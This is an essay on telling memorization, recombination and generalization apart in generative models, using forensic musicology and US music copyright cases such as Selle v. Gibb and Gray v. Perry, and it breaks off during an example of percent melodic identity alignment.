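# Telling Generalization from Recombination of Training Examples in Generative Models, with Lessons from Forensic Musicology

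## What has to be judged: copying, recombination and generalization

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, music or other material after training on a very large number of examples of the same kind. Chatbots, image generators and song generators all contain one. Much of what these models produce looks new, in that the reader or listener cannot name a source. The model may have reproduced an example that person does not know, joined pieces of several examples, or applied something general that it learned from all of them. Which of these happened matters to a songwriter who suspects a theft, and to anyone who wants to know how the model will do on a problem unlike those it trained on.

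Courts have already worked on part of this problem. Forensic musicologists compare songs for legal disputes, usually to help a court decide whether one songwriter copied another. They too start with a finished work and a suspicion of copying, and have to infer how the work was made. Their methods are contested, but the disputes are useful because they show where inferring copying from similarity goes wrong.

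### What a model learns from

A training example is a single item that a model trains on, such as a text, an image, a recording or a worked problem. It may be only part of a work, as when a long book is split into many examples. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay that explains the technology to copyright lawyers, treat each example as one sample from a much larger space. A photograph of a cat, for instance, is one sample from all possible photographs of cats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on each other, until the outputs share statistical properties with the examples. The aim is to model the whole space, using the examples as evidence of what it is like.

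A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It estimates how likely each token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Cooper and Grimmelmann suppose that a model trained on fairy tales might give "time" a 95 percent chance of following "once upon a". It would give "midnight" a small chance, because Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" begins that way. The prediction of "time" draws on so many stories that removing any one would make little difference, but "midnight" depends on a single poem. If the model picks "midnight" and carries on with Poe's next lines, it is reciting the poem. Both probabilities come from the same calculation, and the reader sees neither of them.

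An output that looks new to a reader is only weak evidence that it is new, because no reader knows more than a sliver of what a large model trained on. An output can also match a training text word for word without showing anything about what the model has stored. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and asked it to repeat the text, which it did perfectly. It did equally well with a parody about a diner's recipes, which they had written for the purpose and which ChatGPT had almost certainly never trained on. ChatGPT's ability to repeat a prompt explains both results, so the perfect match with *Star Trek* is not evidence that the model had stored the monologue.

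### Five steps from copy to new rule

Three terms cover the main possibilities. Memorization means storing a specific training example in a model so that someone can extract a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it. Recombination means making an output by joining or rearranging pieces of training examples. Generalization means succeeding on cases unlike the training examples by using structure that the examples share, rather than by relying on any one of them. The boundaries between them are not sharp, so it helps to place them on a five-step scale and illustrate every step with the same short tune.

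Suppose a model has trained on several thousand simple eight-note tunes in C major. One, the "mill tune", goes E G A G F D E C. Another, the "ferry tune", goes C C D E G E D C. The model then produces a tune whose opening matches or resembles the opening of the mill tune.

| Step | Output | How it relates to the training tunes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copy | E G A G F D E C | The mill tune, unchanged |
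| 2. Near copy | F♯ A B A G E F♯ D | The mill tune, moved up a whole tone |
| 3. Splice of several sources | E G A G G E D C | First half of the mill tune, second half of the ferry tune |
| 4. Rule-governed combination of known parts | E G A G D F G F | The mill tune's opening figure, then the same figure one step lower; many training tunes repeat a figure this way, but none does it with this figure |
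| 5. New part or rule | E G A G E C B C | The same figure, then its mirror image, with each rise turned into an equal fall and each fall into a rise; no training tune does this |

Whether the near copy counts as a match depends on the measure. A program that compares the notes position by position finds no match between F♯ A B A G E F♯ D and the mill tune. A program that compares the distances between successive notes finds an exact copy, and a listener would also hear the same tune.

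No rule governs the join in the splice. The result will probably sound passable, but only because the two halves happen to be in the same key. In Step 4, if D F G F occurs in no training tune, splicing could not have produced the second half, so the model must have learned to repeat a figure lower down independently of the particular figures it trained on. But if one forgotten tune among the thousands does contain D F G F, the same eight notes could be a splice after all. The notes would be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, one would have to give the model other opening figures and see whether it repeats those lower down too.

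"New" at step 5 means new relative to the training examples. Composers have turned melodies upside down for centuries, but if a model did so without any example of the device in its training data, the device would still count as new. This step is the hardest to establish because somebody has to show that the device is nowhere in the training data, which for a real model is enormous.

A single output can also belong to more than one step. In the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) corrupted sentences and had small language models restore them. The models were confident about most of the tokens they restored correctly and less certain about those they replaced with something else. Recall and invention could thus occur in the same sentence, although the gap in confidence narrowed in the larger models. It may therefore be a mistake to assign an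 output to a step before deciding which part of it is at issue.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

People use "memorized" loosely, for both what a model contains and what it has just produced. Cooper and Grimmelmann apply the term to what the model contains. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. The reconstruction can be by any means, including prompting and direct examination of the parameters. The phrase "that specific piece" excludes similarities that reflect a pattern common to many examples.

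Regurgitation occurs when a model generates a near-exact copy of a piece of training data, whether or not the user intended it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. Every regurgitation shows that the model had memorized something, but a model can also memorize material without regurgitating it, so finding no copies in its outputs does not prove that it memorized nothing. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw an analogy, which they call imperfect, to the scanned books in Google Books. Google holds complete images of the pages but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews, so searchers never see those pages. Similarly, a model may have memorized a song that short prompts never bring out, or that a filter blocks before it reaches the user.

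The definition also needs a minimum probability. A machine that emits random letters has a tiny chance of typing *A Tale of Two Cities*, but that doesn't mean the novel is stored in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore require the probability of a near-exact copy to be high enough to rule out coincidence.

They deliberately leave "near-exact" and "substantial" open, and regard memorization as one extreme on a continuum of ways to learn. Their definition covers the exact copy on the scale above, and also the near copy under any similarity measure that suits music. The splice is harder to classify. Half of the mill tune is arguably a substantial portion of it, but an output made of forty fragments from forty songs might contain no substantial portion of any of them. It would then fall outside the definition even though the model had copied every note. A finding of "no memorization" therefore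 cannot by itself support a claim of generalization, because it leaves the middle of the scale unexamined.

Memorization is not always a fault. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which a useful model ought to reproduce exactly.

### Why the opposition is not clean

An output can be both recombination and generalization, so proof of one doesn't count against the other. Step 4 is an example. Its opening figure is familiar, and so is the device of repeating a figure lower down, but the tune is new, and it works because of structure that many training tunes share. Similarly, nearly every sentence people say arranges familiar words according to grammar, and reusing those words doesn't show that the speaker has failed to learn the language.

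Recombination describes where the parts of an output came from, so finding every part in the training data doesn't settle whether the model generalized. That depends on why the result works. The most important division for judging a model is between steps 3 and 4, where the parts may be equally old and the difference is whether a learned rule governs how they are combined.

Memorization and generalization can also occur in the same model, so a model that copies one image may still generalize on the next. Learning theorists long regarded memorization as a sign that a model was fitting noise. Pham recounts later work showing that networks that can fit randomly labeled data perfectly also generalize on real data, and that memorizing rare examples can even be necessary for good performance. In Pham's own experiments, image generators reproduced their training images when trained on few and made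 new ones when trained on many. Around the transition, the models repeatedly generated certain blends of stored images that matched none of them, just as they repeatedly generated memorized images. Pham interprets these blends as the first signs of creative ability but does not claim to have proved that they cause it.

If using inherited material disqualified a work from being new, there would be very little new music by anybody. In *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered whether Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". Quoting a judge's remark from 1845, the court said that music "borrows, and must necessarily borrow". The claim rested on a four-chord progression and the slightly early timing of some of its chord changes. The court found the combination too commonplace to protect and warned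 against a monopoly over basic building blocks.

### The claim that it is all remixing

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that some critics ignore what a generative model can draw from many examples together when they call every output a mosaic or collage of rearranged training data. An image generator's learned concepts, they argue, are far more abstract than pixels, and most of them come from numerous images rather than one. Describing the novel *Infinite Jest* as a collage of words, with a "the" from *Moby Dick* and a "who" from Dr. Seuss, would entirely miss how the book relates to the rest of literature.

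This is a good reply to the claim about all outputs, but it does not show that any particular output is free of copying. They also point out that a generated picture of a living room might have a faithful copy of a real painting on its wall.

The January 2025 Freethought Blogs post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* makes what seems the more basic objection, that the remixing claim is too vague to verify. Most people would agree that combining one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain is regurgitation, but combining one word from each is just language, so the answer depends on the size of the pieces. The post calls the usual retort, that all human art is remixing too, equally unhelpful for the same reason.

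Matthew Sag's 2025 essay *Skater Beagle and the Puzzle of AI Creativity* discusses an AI-generated picture of a skateboarding dog. Sag describes such outputs as "not from nothing, but not a remix", and illustrates this with a straight line drawn through five dots on a graph. The line passes through (6, 6), a point the data imply although no dot lies there. A curve through the same dots reaches a height of 6 at a different point, (4, 6), so what the data imply depends partly on the kind of model fitted to them.

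The analogy is helpful, but defenders of the remix view could also use it to support their own side. Under the usual least-squares method, the height of the line at any place is a weighted sum of the heights of the dots, so in that sense the new point is a mixture of the old ones. The line is more than a mixture because it may also correctly predict dots that nobody has plotted yet, and we can check whether it does. The remix claim could become checkable too, if its proponents said how large the pieces are and whether anything general governs how they fit together.

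### Three questions from a music case

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner of a valid copyright must show that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the copying took enough protected material to be unlawful. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts infer it from the defendant's opportunity to copy and the similarity between the works. This leaves three questions to answer.

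The question of access is whether the songwriter or model had a real opportunity to encounter the earlier work. A songwriter might have heard it on the radio or through a shared producer. A work can reach a model through its training data, the prompt, a search tool, or help from a person.

*Is the likeness evidence of copying?* Lawyers call such likeness probative similarity. It has to point to copying rather than to coincidence, a common earlier source, or independent creation, which means arriving at the same result without having copied it. The last of these is a live possibility: the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* notes that authors working separately can produce shockingly similar works. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule* explains that elements outside copyright protection count here as well, which makes sense, since an unprotected oddity can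 give a copyist away as surely as a protected chorus. The counterpart for a model is an output that closely resembles one training example and differs markedly from all the others. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider this strong evidence that the model has memorized that work. (How musicologists weigh such likenesses between songs is a subject of its own.)

*Do the works share enough protected material?* This is the question of substantial similarity, and the length of the shared material does not settle it. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one court that found "E.T. Phone home!" on a mug enough to infringe the film, and another that refused copyright to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". The same question applies in a lawsuit over a model's output. In a test of what the model can do, legal protection is irrelevant, and the question is whether the claim of ability rests on the shared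 material. If a model's proof overlaps with a published one, sharing the one clever step matters a great deal to that claim, while sharing only the standard opening definitions matters little.

The last two questions are easy to confuse, partly because the Second Circuit uses "substantial similarity" both for the likeness that helps to prove copying and for the likeness that makes copying unlawful. In *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), which concerned the opening of "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit separated "copying" from "unlawful appropriation". It also abolished its inverse ratio rule, under which strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity a plaintiff needed to show. Abolishing the rule also makes sense for generative models. A model trained on much of the public internet has had access to almost everything there, so under the rule a plaintiff might need to show very little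 similarity.

### Where the two tasks part

Copyright protects expression but leaves ideas free. The Second Circuit, following the Supreme Court, says this is meant to encourage others to build on the ideas and information in a work. Researchers testing a model's capability have nearly the opposite interest, because they want to trace the idea or method and the wording hardly matters.

The verdict on infringement can therefore differ from the verdict on generalization in either direction. Suppose a model takes a published proof, renames the variables and rewrites every sentence. There may be no infringement, because anyone was free to use the method, but the output is almost no evidence that the model can find proofs. Now suppose a model solves a previously unsolved problem and explains the background in two paragraphs copied word for word from a textbook. The textbook's publisher may have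 a complaint, but the solution is still evidence that the model can solve new problems.

The same goes for common material. In the Sheeran case, the defense's expert found the disputed combination of chords and rhythm in two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The court used this finding to show that the shared material is common property, and distinguished that from using it to identify an earlier source from which both songwriters might have borrowed. Only the second use bears on how a work came about, so only that use carries over directly to a model. Common devices can still be useful in a capability test. A judge sets aside the habit of repeating a figure one step lower because it belongs to everyone, but a researcher testing whether a model has learned to compose would look for that habit applied to a figure that has never been repeated that way before.

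Independent creation counts in both tasks, even when the result already exists. A songwriter who arrives at an existing melody without copying it has not infringed, and copyright has never required a work to be wholly novel. Likewise, a model that proves a known theorem without having seen the proof, or anything close to it, has shown the ability to prove it.

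## How forensic musicologists compare two songs

A forensic musicologist's work usually begins when a lawyer for one side sends over two songs and asks whether they are alike. Vanderbilt Law School's *When Prior Art Applies to Copyright Law* puts the profession at a few dozen people, fewer than ten of whom appear regularly in litigation. Mark Avsec (2004) describes their usual order of work in *Nonconventional Musical Analysis and Disguised Infringement*. Avsec wrote and produced pop songs before becoming a lawyer, and he opposes speculative lawsuits. Most of the steps guard against a particular mistake, either imagining a likeness or exaggerating a real one.

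### From two recordings to a report

After listening to both songs, the expert writes them out in notation. The safest approach is to transcribe and analyze each song separately before comparing them. Reynolds, in *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*, calls the separate analysis fundamental. Any analysis divides a song into segments, and an expert who divides one song using the other as a guide can create matches that don't correspond to anything in the divided song's own phrasing. Similarly, if a singer slides between two pitches, an expert with the other song in mind may write down whichever pitch matches.

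The expert then moves both songs into the same key, almost always C major, so that a difference in key doesn't hide a shared tune. In Avsec's example, a four-bar melody in D major and another in F major have a similar rhythm but look quite different on the page. Once both are in C major, the two melodies have the same notes in the second and fourth bars.

Undoing a change of key is uncontroversial, but undoing other changes is more doubtful. The musicologist Judith Finell has argued that some composers disguise their copying, and that experts should look for the disguise. A theme on scale positions 5-5-4-3-2 in a tango rhythm might become 2-2-3-4-5 in the same rhythm. Finell thinks listeners may get much the same impression even though the notes now run the opposite way. Avsec replies that reversing, stretching and inverting a figure are ordinary techniques of composition, and that an expert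 allowed to undo all of them can make any two pieces match. For instance, the main motif of the *Star Wars* theme is the mirror image of "Born Free", which came out eleven years earlier, but Avsec does not suspect John Williams of theft.

Avsec has the stronger argument. Each extra transformation an expert may try is another chance to find an accidental match, so the expert should at least decide which transformations to try before comparing the songs. Finell is still right that a listener can hear a similarity that a note-by-note comparison misses.

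Once both songs are in the same key, the expert writes one above the other and marks where the notes match. Two songs in C major will share most of their notes, so the alignment shows which of the shared notes also come in the same order and at the same point in the phrase. Avsec quotes Finell's criterion for melodies, which is that a large share of the pitches should match in both sequence and rhythm. Rhythm matters because the same pitches with different durations can sound like a different tune.

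Matching chords count for much less than matching melodies. Songwriters have put hundreds of tunes over the progression C major, A minor, F major, G major, so sharing it suggests copying only if the melodies are also similar. Avsec treats form, style and instrumentation the same way, as support for a case already based on melody. Very unusual features are an exception. If two recordings use a bouncing basketball as a bass drum, someone who made the later one probably heard the earlier one, although copying the sound does not by itself infringe the copyright in the composition.

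The musicologist then searches for prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the shared feature. The search is meant to show whether the two songwriters could have separately arrived at a phrase already in wide use, or taken it from the same older song. It also covers the conventions of a genre and the basic materials of music, such as scales. The matching second bars in Avsec's example do little more than follow the C major scale, so a plaintiff relying on them would need a good deal of other evidence.

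Finally, the expert writes a report and later testifies. Musicologize's *Music Expert Witness Services*, a practitioner's guide for clients, says a non-musician must be able to follow the explanation, and an opposing expert must not be able to distort it easily. Reynolds thinks the need for simplicity has done harm because it pushes experts toward counting identical notes, which jurors grasp at once but which has little to do with how music sounds. A count gives a passing note as much weight as the note on which a phrase comes to rest. Reynolds wants experts to show which notes are essential to the tune and which decorate it, and to use several methods that check each other.

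### What the expert is asked to prove

In 1945 the songwriter Ira Arnstein sued Cole Porter, claiming that Porter had stolen "Night and Day", "Don't Fence Me In" and other hits from him. Arnstein said Porter had got hold of his music partly by sending "stooges" to watch him. The trial judge called the story fantastic and threw the case out. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the decision in 1946. One of Arnstein's pieces had sold more than a million copies, so a jury could reasonably conclude that Porter had heard it.

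In *Arnstein v. Porter*, Judge Jerome Frank treated copying and unlawful taking as separate questions. Experts may take the songs apart to help a jury decide whether the defendant copied, but Frank held their analysis irrelevant to whether the taking was unlawful. He reasoned that copyright protects the money a composer can expect from the public, so the test is whether the defendant took too much of what pleases ordinary listeners. On that question, an expert may at most help the jury work out how such listeners would react.

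In his commentary on the case for a GW Law collection, Charles Cronin notes that Judge Clark's dissent called this arrangement backward. Clark thought courts first needed experts to tell them how much of the plaintiff's song was protected by copyright. Cronin finds that the songs share only an occasional short figure. For example, the first four notes of Arnstein's "Modern Messiah" also accompany the words "starry skies above" in "Don't Fence Me In". Arnstein got a trial and lost, and in December the court let that result stand in another opinion, also called *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946).

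The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has instead used two tests since *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), and a plaintiff must pass both. Under the extrinsic test, the court breaks the works into elements, removes those that copyright does not protect, and compares the rest by objective criteria. Experts may testify, and a judge can often decide the point without a jury. The intrinsic test, which is now being challenged, is how similar the works seem to an ordinary reasonable person without expert help.

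The musicologist's job now seems to differ between New York and California, although Avsec argues that it is the same in practice. In California, a court applying the extrinsic test has to decide which parts of a song are protected, and few judges can do that for music without help. According to Vanderbilt Law School, the Ninth Circuit declared in 2004 that music cases required expert testimony. An expert there helps to settle what a defendant was free to take, which under *Arnstein* is outside the expert's role. The limit in New York is less strict than it sounds, though. The Second Circuit relied on earlier songs found by a defense expert when it ruled for Ed Sheeran in 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Ed Sheeran Copyright Trial Hinges on Music Experts, Song History* (2023) describes musicologists clashing before a Manhattan jury over the same song.

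### Selle v. Gibb: a strong likeness and no access

In 1978 Ronald Selle, an Illinois antique dealer with a master's degree in music education, was working in the yard when he heard "How Deep Is Your Love" by the Bee Gees on a neighbor's cassette player. It sounded to him like "Let It End", a song he had written in 1975.

Selle's expert at the 1983 trial was Arrand Parsons, a music theorist at Northwestern University. Parsons gave each juror printed cards with transparent overlays, on which numbered red arrows joined the matching notes. In the opening eight bars, 24 notes matched in pitch and position, which is 71 percent of the 34 notes in Selle's melody and 60 percent of the 40 in the Bee Gees'. In the last four bars, 14 notes matched in pitch and 11 in rhythm. Parsons testified that the songs could not have been written independently.

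Robert Osterberg, the Bee Gees' lawyer, then asked Parsons about other popular songs. Parsons had never compared two of them before this case, and he had listened to none of the eighteen Bee Gees albums Osterberg named. He also admitted that he did not know whether popular songs tend to resemble each other closely. That admission did the most damage, because 24 matching notes mean little without knowing how many to expect between unrelated songs. Osterberg also asked whether copying was the only way the closing theme could have come about, and Parsons would not say that it was.

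Selle's side then called Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees, who listened to an excerpt from "Let It End" and identified it as "How Deep Is Your Love". The jury found for Selle, but the judge set the verdict aside, and the Seventh Circuit agreed in 1984. The opinion, which Cronin reproduces, is mainly about whether the Bee Gees had access to Selle's song. Selle had played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies according to the court, or fourteen according to Reynolds, and nothing connected any of those companies to the Bee Gees. The Bee Gees presented witnesses and a work tape from a studio in a French château, on which the song gradually takes shape. Reynolds considers the tape weak evidence, because composing happens in the mind and a recording may catch only the later stages. But Selle's side offered nothing to rebut it.

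The court accepted that a striking similarity can help prove access if it all but rules out innocent explanations. Whether it does depends largely on how unusual the shared passages are, not just on how many notes are identical. A mistake or an unexpected break in the meter that appears in both songs would suggest copying. Even then, the court wanted some other evidence that the defendant could have heard the song. Otherwise, it reasoned, someone who had kept a song locked away could win on similarity alone. It contrasted Selle's song with the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", which had topped the American charts for five weeks. A court could therefore infer that George Harrison had heard that song and copied it unconsciously in "My Sweet Lord".

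Cronin reports that critics find this rule too hard on plaintiffs, and they have a point. If a stranger reproduced a locked-away symphony note for note, most people would conclude that the stranger had somehow got access to it. But "Let It End" and "How Deep Is Your Love" are far less similar than that, and Parsons gave the jury no way to judge how similar they were.

### Gray v. Perry: a verdict undone by common material

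In *Gray v. Perry*, Marcus Gray, a Christian hip-hop artist who records as Flame, and two colleagues claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" copied an ostinato from their 2008 song "Joyful Noise". An ostinato is a short instrumental figure that repeats. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal in 2022 as *Gray v. Hudson*, using Perry's legal name. The numbers below give each note's place in the minor scale, which removes the difference in key between the two songs.

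| Figure | Scale positions |
|---|---|
| "Dark Horse" | 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5 |
| "Joyful Noise", first half | 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-1 |
| "Joyful Noise", second half | 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-6 |

The notes are all the same length, apart from some slides in "Joyful Noise". The plaintiffs' musicologist, Todd Decker, listed "five or six points of similarity", including the length, the rhythm, the pitches and the synthesizer sound. Decker conceded that no single similarity would have been enough and relied on the combination. Lawrence Ferrara, for the defense, pointed to the endings, where "Dark Horse" leaps from 1 to 5 and "Joyful Noise" moves by step from 2 to 1. Ferrara also found the shared opening in "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" and something close to it in "Merrily We Roll Along". The jury sided with Gray and awarded about $2.8 million.

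The trial judge threw out the verdict in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. Taking Decker's points individually, the appeals court reasoned that nobody can own the minor scale or the idea of eight even notes, and that a sequence of pitches without its rhythm is not a melody. The "pingy" synthesizer sound belongs to a recording, but Gray had sued over the composition. The court then considered the combination, since an original arrangement of ordinary parts can be protected. It found that the songs shared two neighboring notes of a descending scale, with some repetition, and that protecting this would come close to giving someone ownership of the scale.

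The result is sensible, but the prior art matched the disputed figures less closely than it may seem. Both older songs use the major scale, and "Merrily We Roll Along" has three 3s where the disputed figures have four, with the third 3 held twice as long. Decker had also testified that completely even rhythms are uncommon in pop. Ferrara's examples are therefore stronger evidence that the pitches were ordinary than that the whole figure was. How common the whole figure is is partly a statistical question, which comes up again under "Discounting what is common".

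The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether Perry's team had copied "Joyful Noise". The jury had found that they had a reasonable opportunity to hear the song, which had millions of views online, and the appeals court did not review that finding because it could resolve the case without doing so. The decision means that the figure was free to use whether or not they had copied it, although it is sometimes misread as clearing Perry of copying.

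### Williams v. Gaye: what counts as the song

Four years earlier, the same court had let stand a jury's verdict that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got To Give It Up". The melodic evidence in that case looks thinner. Finell, the musicologist who had warned of disguised copying, and another expert, Dr. Monson, testified for the Gaye family. According to the majority's account, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit says ‘Blurred Lines’ Infringed Marvin Gaye’s ‘Got To Give It Up’* (2018), Finell found some similarity in nearly every bar of "Blurred Lines". The similarities the experts listed included hooks, bass melodies, and the placement of the rap and of passages in a speech-like style.

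Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented. As quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says It's Okay To Copyright An Entire Style Of Music*, she says that the songs differ in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the majority had let the Gayes "copyright a musical style". An expert can find a resemblance in almost every bar of two songs that do not share a tune, if a similar kind of bass line, layout or general feel counts. Nguyen also denied that the case was a battle of experts over facts. If the two sides largely agreed about what was in the music, their dispute was over whether copyright protected the shared parts, which is a question for a judge.

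In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the Ninth Circuit majority held that Gaye's song had broad protection because musical compositions are not confined to a narrow range of expression. Jones Day's *Blurred Lines Between Inspiration and Infringement* (2018) stresses the narrower ground for the ruling, deference to the jury. The judges asked whether there was an "absolute absence of evidence" for the verdict, and Finell's testimony made it hard to say there was.

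Judge Milan Smith wrote the appeals court's opinions in both *Williams* and *Gray*, so a change of judge does not explain the different outcomes. In *Gray*, the trial judge had overturned the jury's verdict before the appeal, and the appeals court examined for itself whether the shared material was original. In *Williams*, it mostly deferred to the jury. *Williams* is therefore weak support for the view that musicologists can show that a "feel" belongs to one composer. It is better evidence that a long list of similarities can persuade a jury when nobody first removes those common to many songs.

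Feel is also hard to separate from performance. In its notes on the case, GW Law highlights an exchange at oral argument in which Nguyen and Kathleen Sullivan, the lawyer for Thicke and Williams, discussed whether jurors who hear the recordings may react to features of the performance that aren't in the written composition. Transcription is supposed to prevent that, but it also removes much of what listeners recognize.

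### Prior art and the question of what deserves protection

*Authoring Prior Art* (Fishman and Garcia, 2023) examines how forensic musicologists use earlier songs, based on interviews with six of them and an analysis of fifty reports. The field is small. According to Lisa Larrimore Ouellette's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, ten people wrote all fifty reports, and one of them wrote 23 of the 29 for defendants.

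All the experts used prior art to judge how likely it was that one song had been copied from another, and whether the similarity mattered. Some explained that they search earlier music partly so that the law does not grant exclusive rights over something too slight to deserve them. Defense experts typically argued in their reports that older songs also contained the disputed features. Plaintiffs' experts generally replied that the older songs were not that similar, and did not object to the search itself.

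Using prior art to judge a likeness's importance departs from copyright tradition, which was not supposed to work like patent law. Nobody can patent an invention that is already known, or an obvious step beyond what is known, even if the inventor worked it out alone. Copyright allows for independent creation, so earlier songs traditionally served to show that a likeness could be innocent. In *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co* (1946), for example, the Second Circuit found the shared notes so trite that coincidence remained an adequate explanation. An expert who calls a likeness unimportant because older songs contain it is instead judging what the plaintiff ought to own. *Prior Art* (Leo, 2024) therefore describes prior art as the experts' proxy for originality.

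Ouellette thinks the break with tradition is smaller than it looks. Judges have always ignored stock material such as star-crossed lovers or a shootout in a Western, which they recognize as stock because they know earlier examples. In music, they need an expert to supply the examples. This is partly right, but an expert with a search tool can find examples that few people know. A phrase found in one forgotten song is not stock material like star-crossed lovers, although both technically count as prior art.

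Some judges now expect experts to search for earlier songs. Ouellette mentions one who dismissed a claim for "failing to consider prior art", and another who dismissed a claim because the plaintiff's report had no information about prior art, while the defense had produced three earlier songs. Fishman and Garcia welcome the experts' influence and argue that courts should listen when specialists converge on a principle, especially as these specialists reported having little contact with each other outside court. But agreement among so few specialists is weaker support for a principle than agreement in a large field would be. Lawyers also choose the experts, and defendants have good reason to keep hiring those who are good at finding old songs.

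Plaintiffs have started to challenge the use of prior art itself, as well as the particular examples. The plaintiff in the case over Sam Smith's "Dancing With A Stranger" calls the defense experts' use of prior art illegitimate in the *Sound and Color v Sam Smith joint brief* (2026), filed that July. It asks the court to strike their opinions under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. In September, the forensic musicology site Musicologize reported that the case was "inexplicably" going to a jury.

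## How reliable the musical comparison is

Courts have heard testimony from forensic musicologists for decades, with little evidence of how often the musicologists are right. Measuring their accuracy would require many pairs of songs for which researchers know whether the later songwriter copied, but in a disputed case nobody outside the studio knows this. Critics have therefore mostly criticized the method on principle. Researchers who wanted measurements have instead tested computer programs and untrained listeners, scoring them against court decisions.

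### The complaint that there is no method

Begault, Heise and Peltier (2014), in *Forensic Musicology*, an overview by practitioners of audio forensics and music, write that the field has "no stated methodology" for reaching an objective result. They point out that two musicologists may agree on every note and chord in a work and still disagree about how similar two phrases are. Other forensic fields that match one sample against another have the same problem. In a report on forensic science that the overview quotes, the US National Research Council found that few such methods had adequate measures of their accuracy.

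Begault and colleagues also list techniques they think experts should give up. One is the mash-up, in which an expert plays two recordings at once, usually after changing the speed or pitch of one to fit the other. The plaintiffs in *Cottrill v. Spears* (2003), a case against Britney Spears, used a mash-up to show how similar the songs were. The defense then made mash-ups with other music, and those sounded similar too. This was in effect a control experiment, and it showed that mash-ups make songs sound similar whether or not anyone has copied.

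Another is what they call analytic exaggeration. In *Johnson v. Gordon*, the plaintiff's expert turned one melody upside down and backwards, altered its rhythm and added an A flat, and even then the third notes of the two phrases did not match. Avsec warned about experts who may undo any transformation they like, and this evidently does happen.

They also reject the "golden ear", an expert's personal impression that two songs sound alike. They know of no evidence that trained listeners are better than anyone else at judging similarity, but the research they cite is about understanding speech in noisy recordings, which is a different skill.

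Yen (2024), a law professor at Boston College, argues more narrowly in *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation* that courts should stop admitting experts' conclusions about whether a defendant copied. Yen considers those conclusions too unreliable to be admissible under the Federal Rules of Evidence, but thinks musicologists are well qualified to point out formal similarities between songs and to help a jury understand whether those similarities suggest copying.

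Saying that a similarity suggests copying is only slightly different from saying that copying happened, and a jury may not notice when a witness moves from one to the other. The distinction still seems right, because to conclude that a songwriter copied, an expert needs to know how often unrelated songs are that similar and whether the songwriter could have heard the earlier song. Parsons, the expert in the Bee Gees case, said that copying had happened without being in a position to judge either.

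### What can be said for the experts

Much of an expert's work is easier to check than the complaint about method suggests. If one side's witness says that 24 notes coincide, the other side's witness can count them. Cross-examination will probably expose a wrong transcription or a mistaken claim that an earlier song contains the disputed phrase. The experts whom Fishman and Garcia interviewed had also developed similar practices with little contact outside court, so the lack of a written method does not mean that everyone works differently.

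Begault and colleagues themselves quote a defense of such testimony. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged compared voice experts to doctors giving prognoses, who get useful clues from many tests but base their opinions on their own experience. Musicologists, however, learn much less from experience than doctors do, because they rarely find out whether the songwriter copied, whereas doctors usually find out whether the patient recovered.

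One proposed remedy is for experts to write down in advance which features they will compare and what will count as a match for each. They would then report every result, including mismatches and sources of uncertainty, in enough detail for another expert to repeat the work. This would rule out much of what went wrong in *Johnson v. Gordon*, because no expert would plan in advance to add an A flat. It would make experts more consistent but would not by itself make them accurate, since two experts could follow the same plan, get the same result and both misinterpret it.

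### Percent melodic identity

A computer program goes further in the same direction, since it applies one rule to every pair of songs. The simplest program with a track record in this field calculates percent melodic identity (PMI). Savage and colleagues introduced it to copyright cases in 2018, borrowing the alignment step that molecular geneticists use to compare proteins. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues applied it to a larger set of cases in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (2023).

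The analyst first moves both melodies into the same key and gives every note the same length, which discards the rhythm. A program then aligns the two sequences of notes, leaving gaps where one melody has a note that the other lacks. It counts the identical notes in the alignment, divides by the average length of the two melodies, and multiplies by 100:

PMI = 100 × identical notes ÷ ((length of melody 1 + length of melody 2) ÷ 2)

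Two melodies of 12 and 14 notes have an average length of 13. If 7 notes are identical, the PMI is 7 ÷ 13 × 100, or 53.8 percent. If 5 are identical, it is 38.5 percent. Yuan and colleagues found that a cutoff of 44.6 percent best separated the cases in which courts had found infringement from the rest, so the melodies would count as infringing with 7 identical notes but not with 5.

The alignment step is less mechanical than it sounds. The figures from "Dark Horse" and the first half of "Joyful Noise", written as positions in the scale, can line up like this:

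| Song | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Horse" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | gap | 1 | 5 |
| "Joyful Noise" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | gap |

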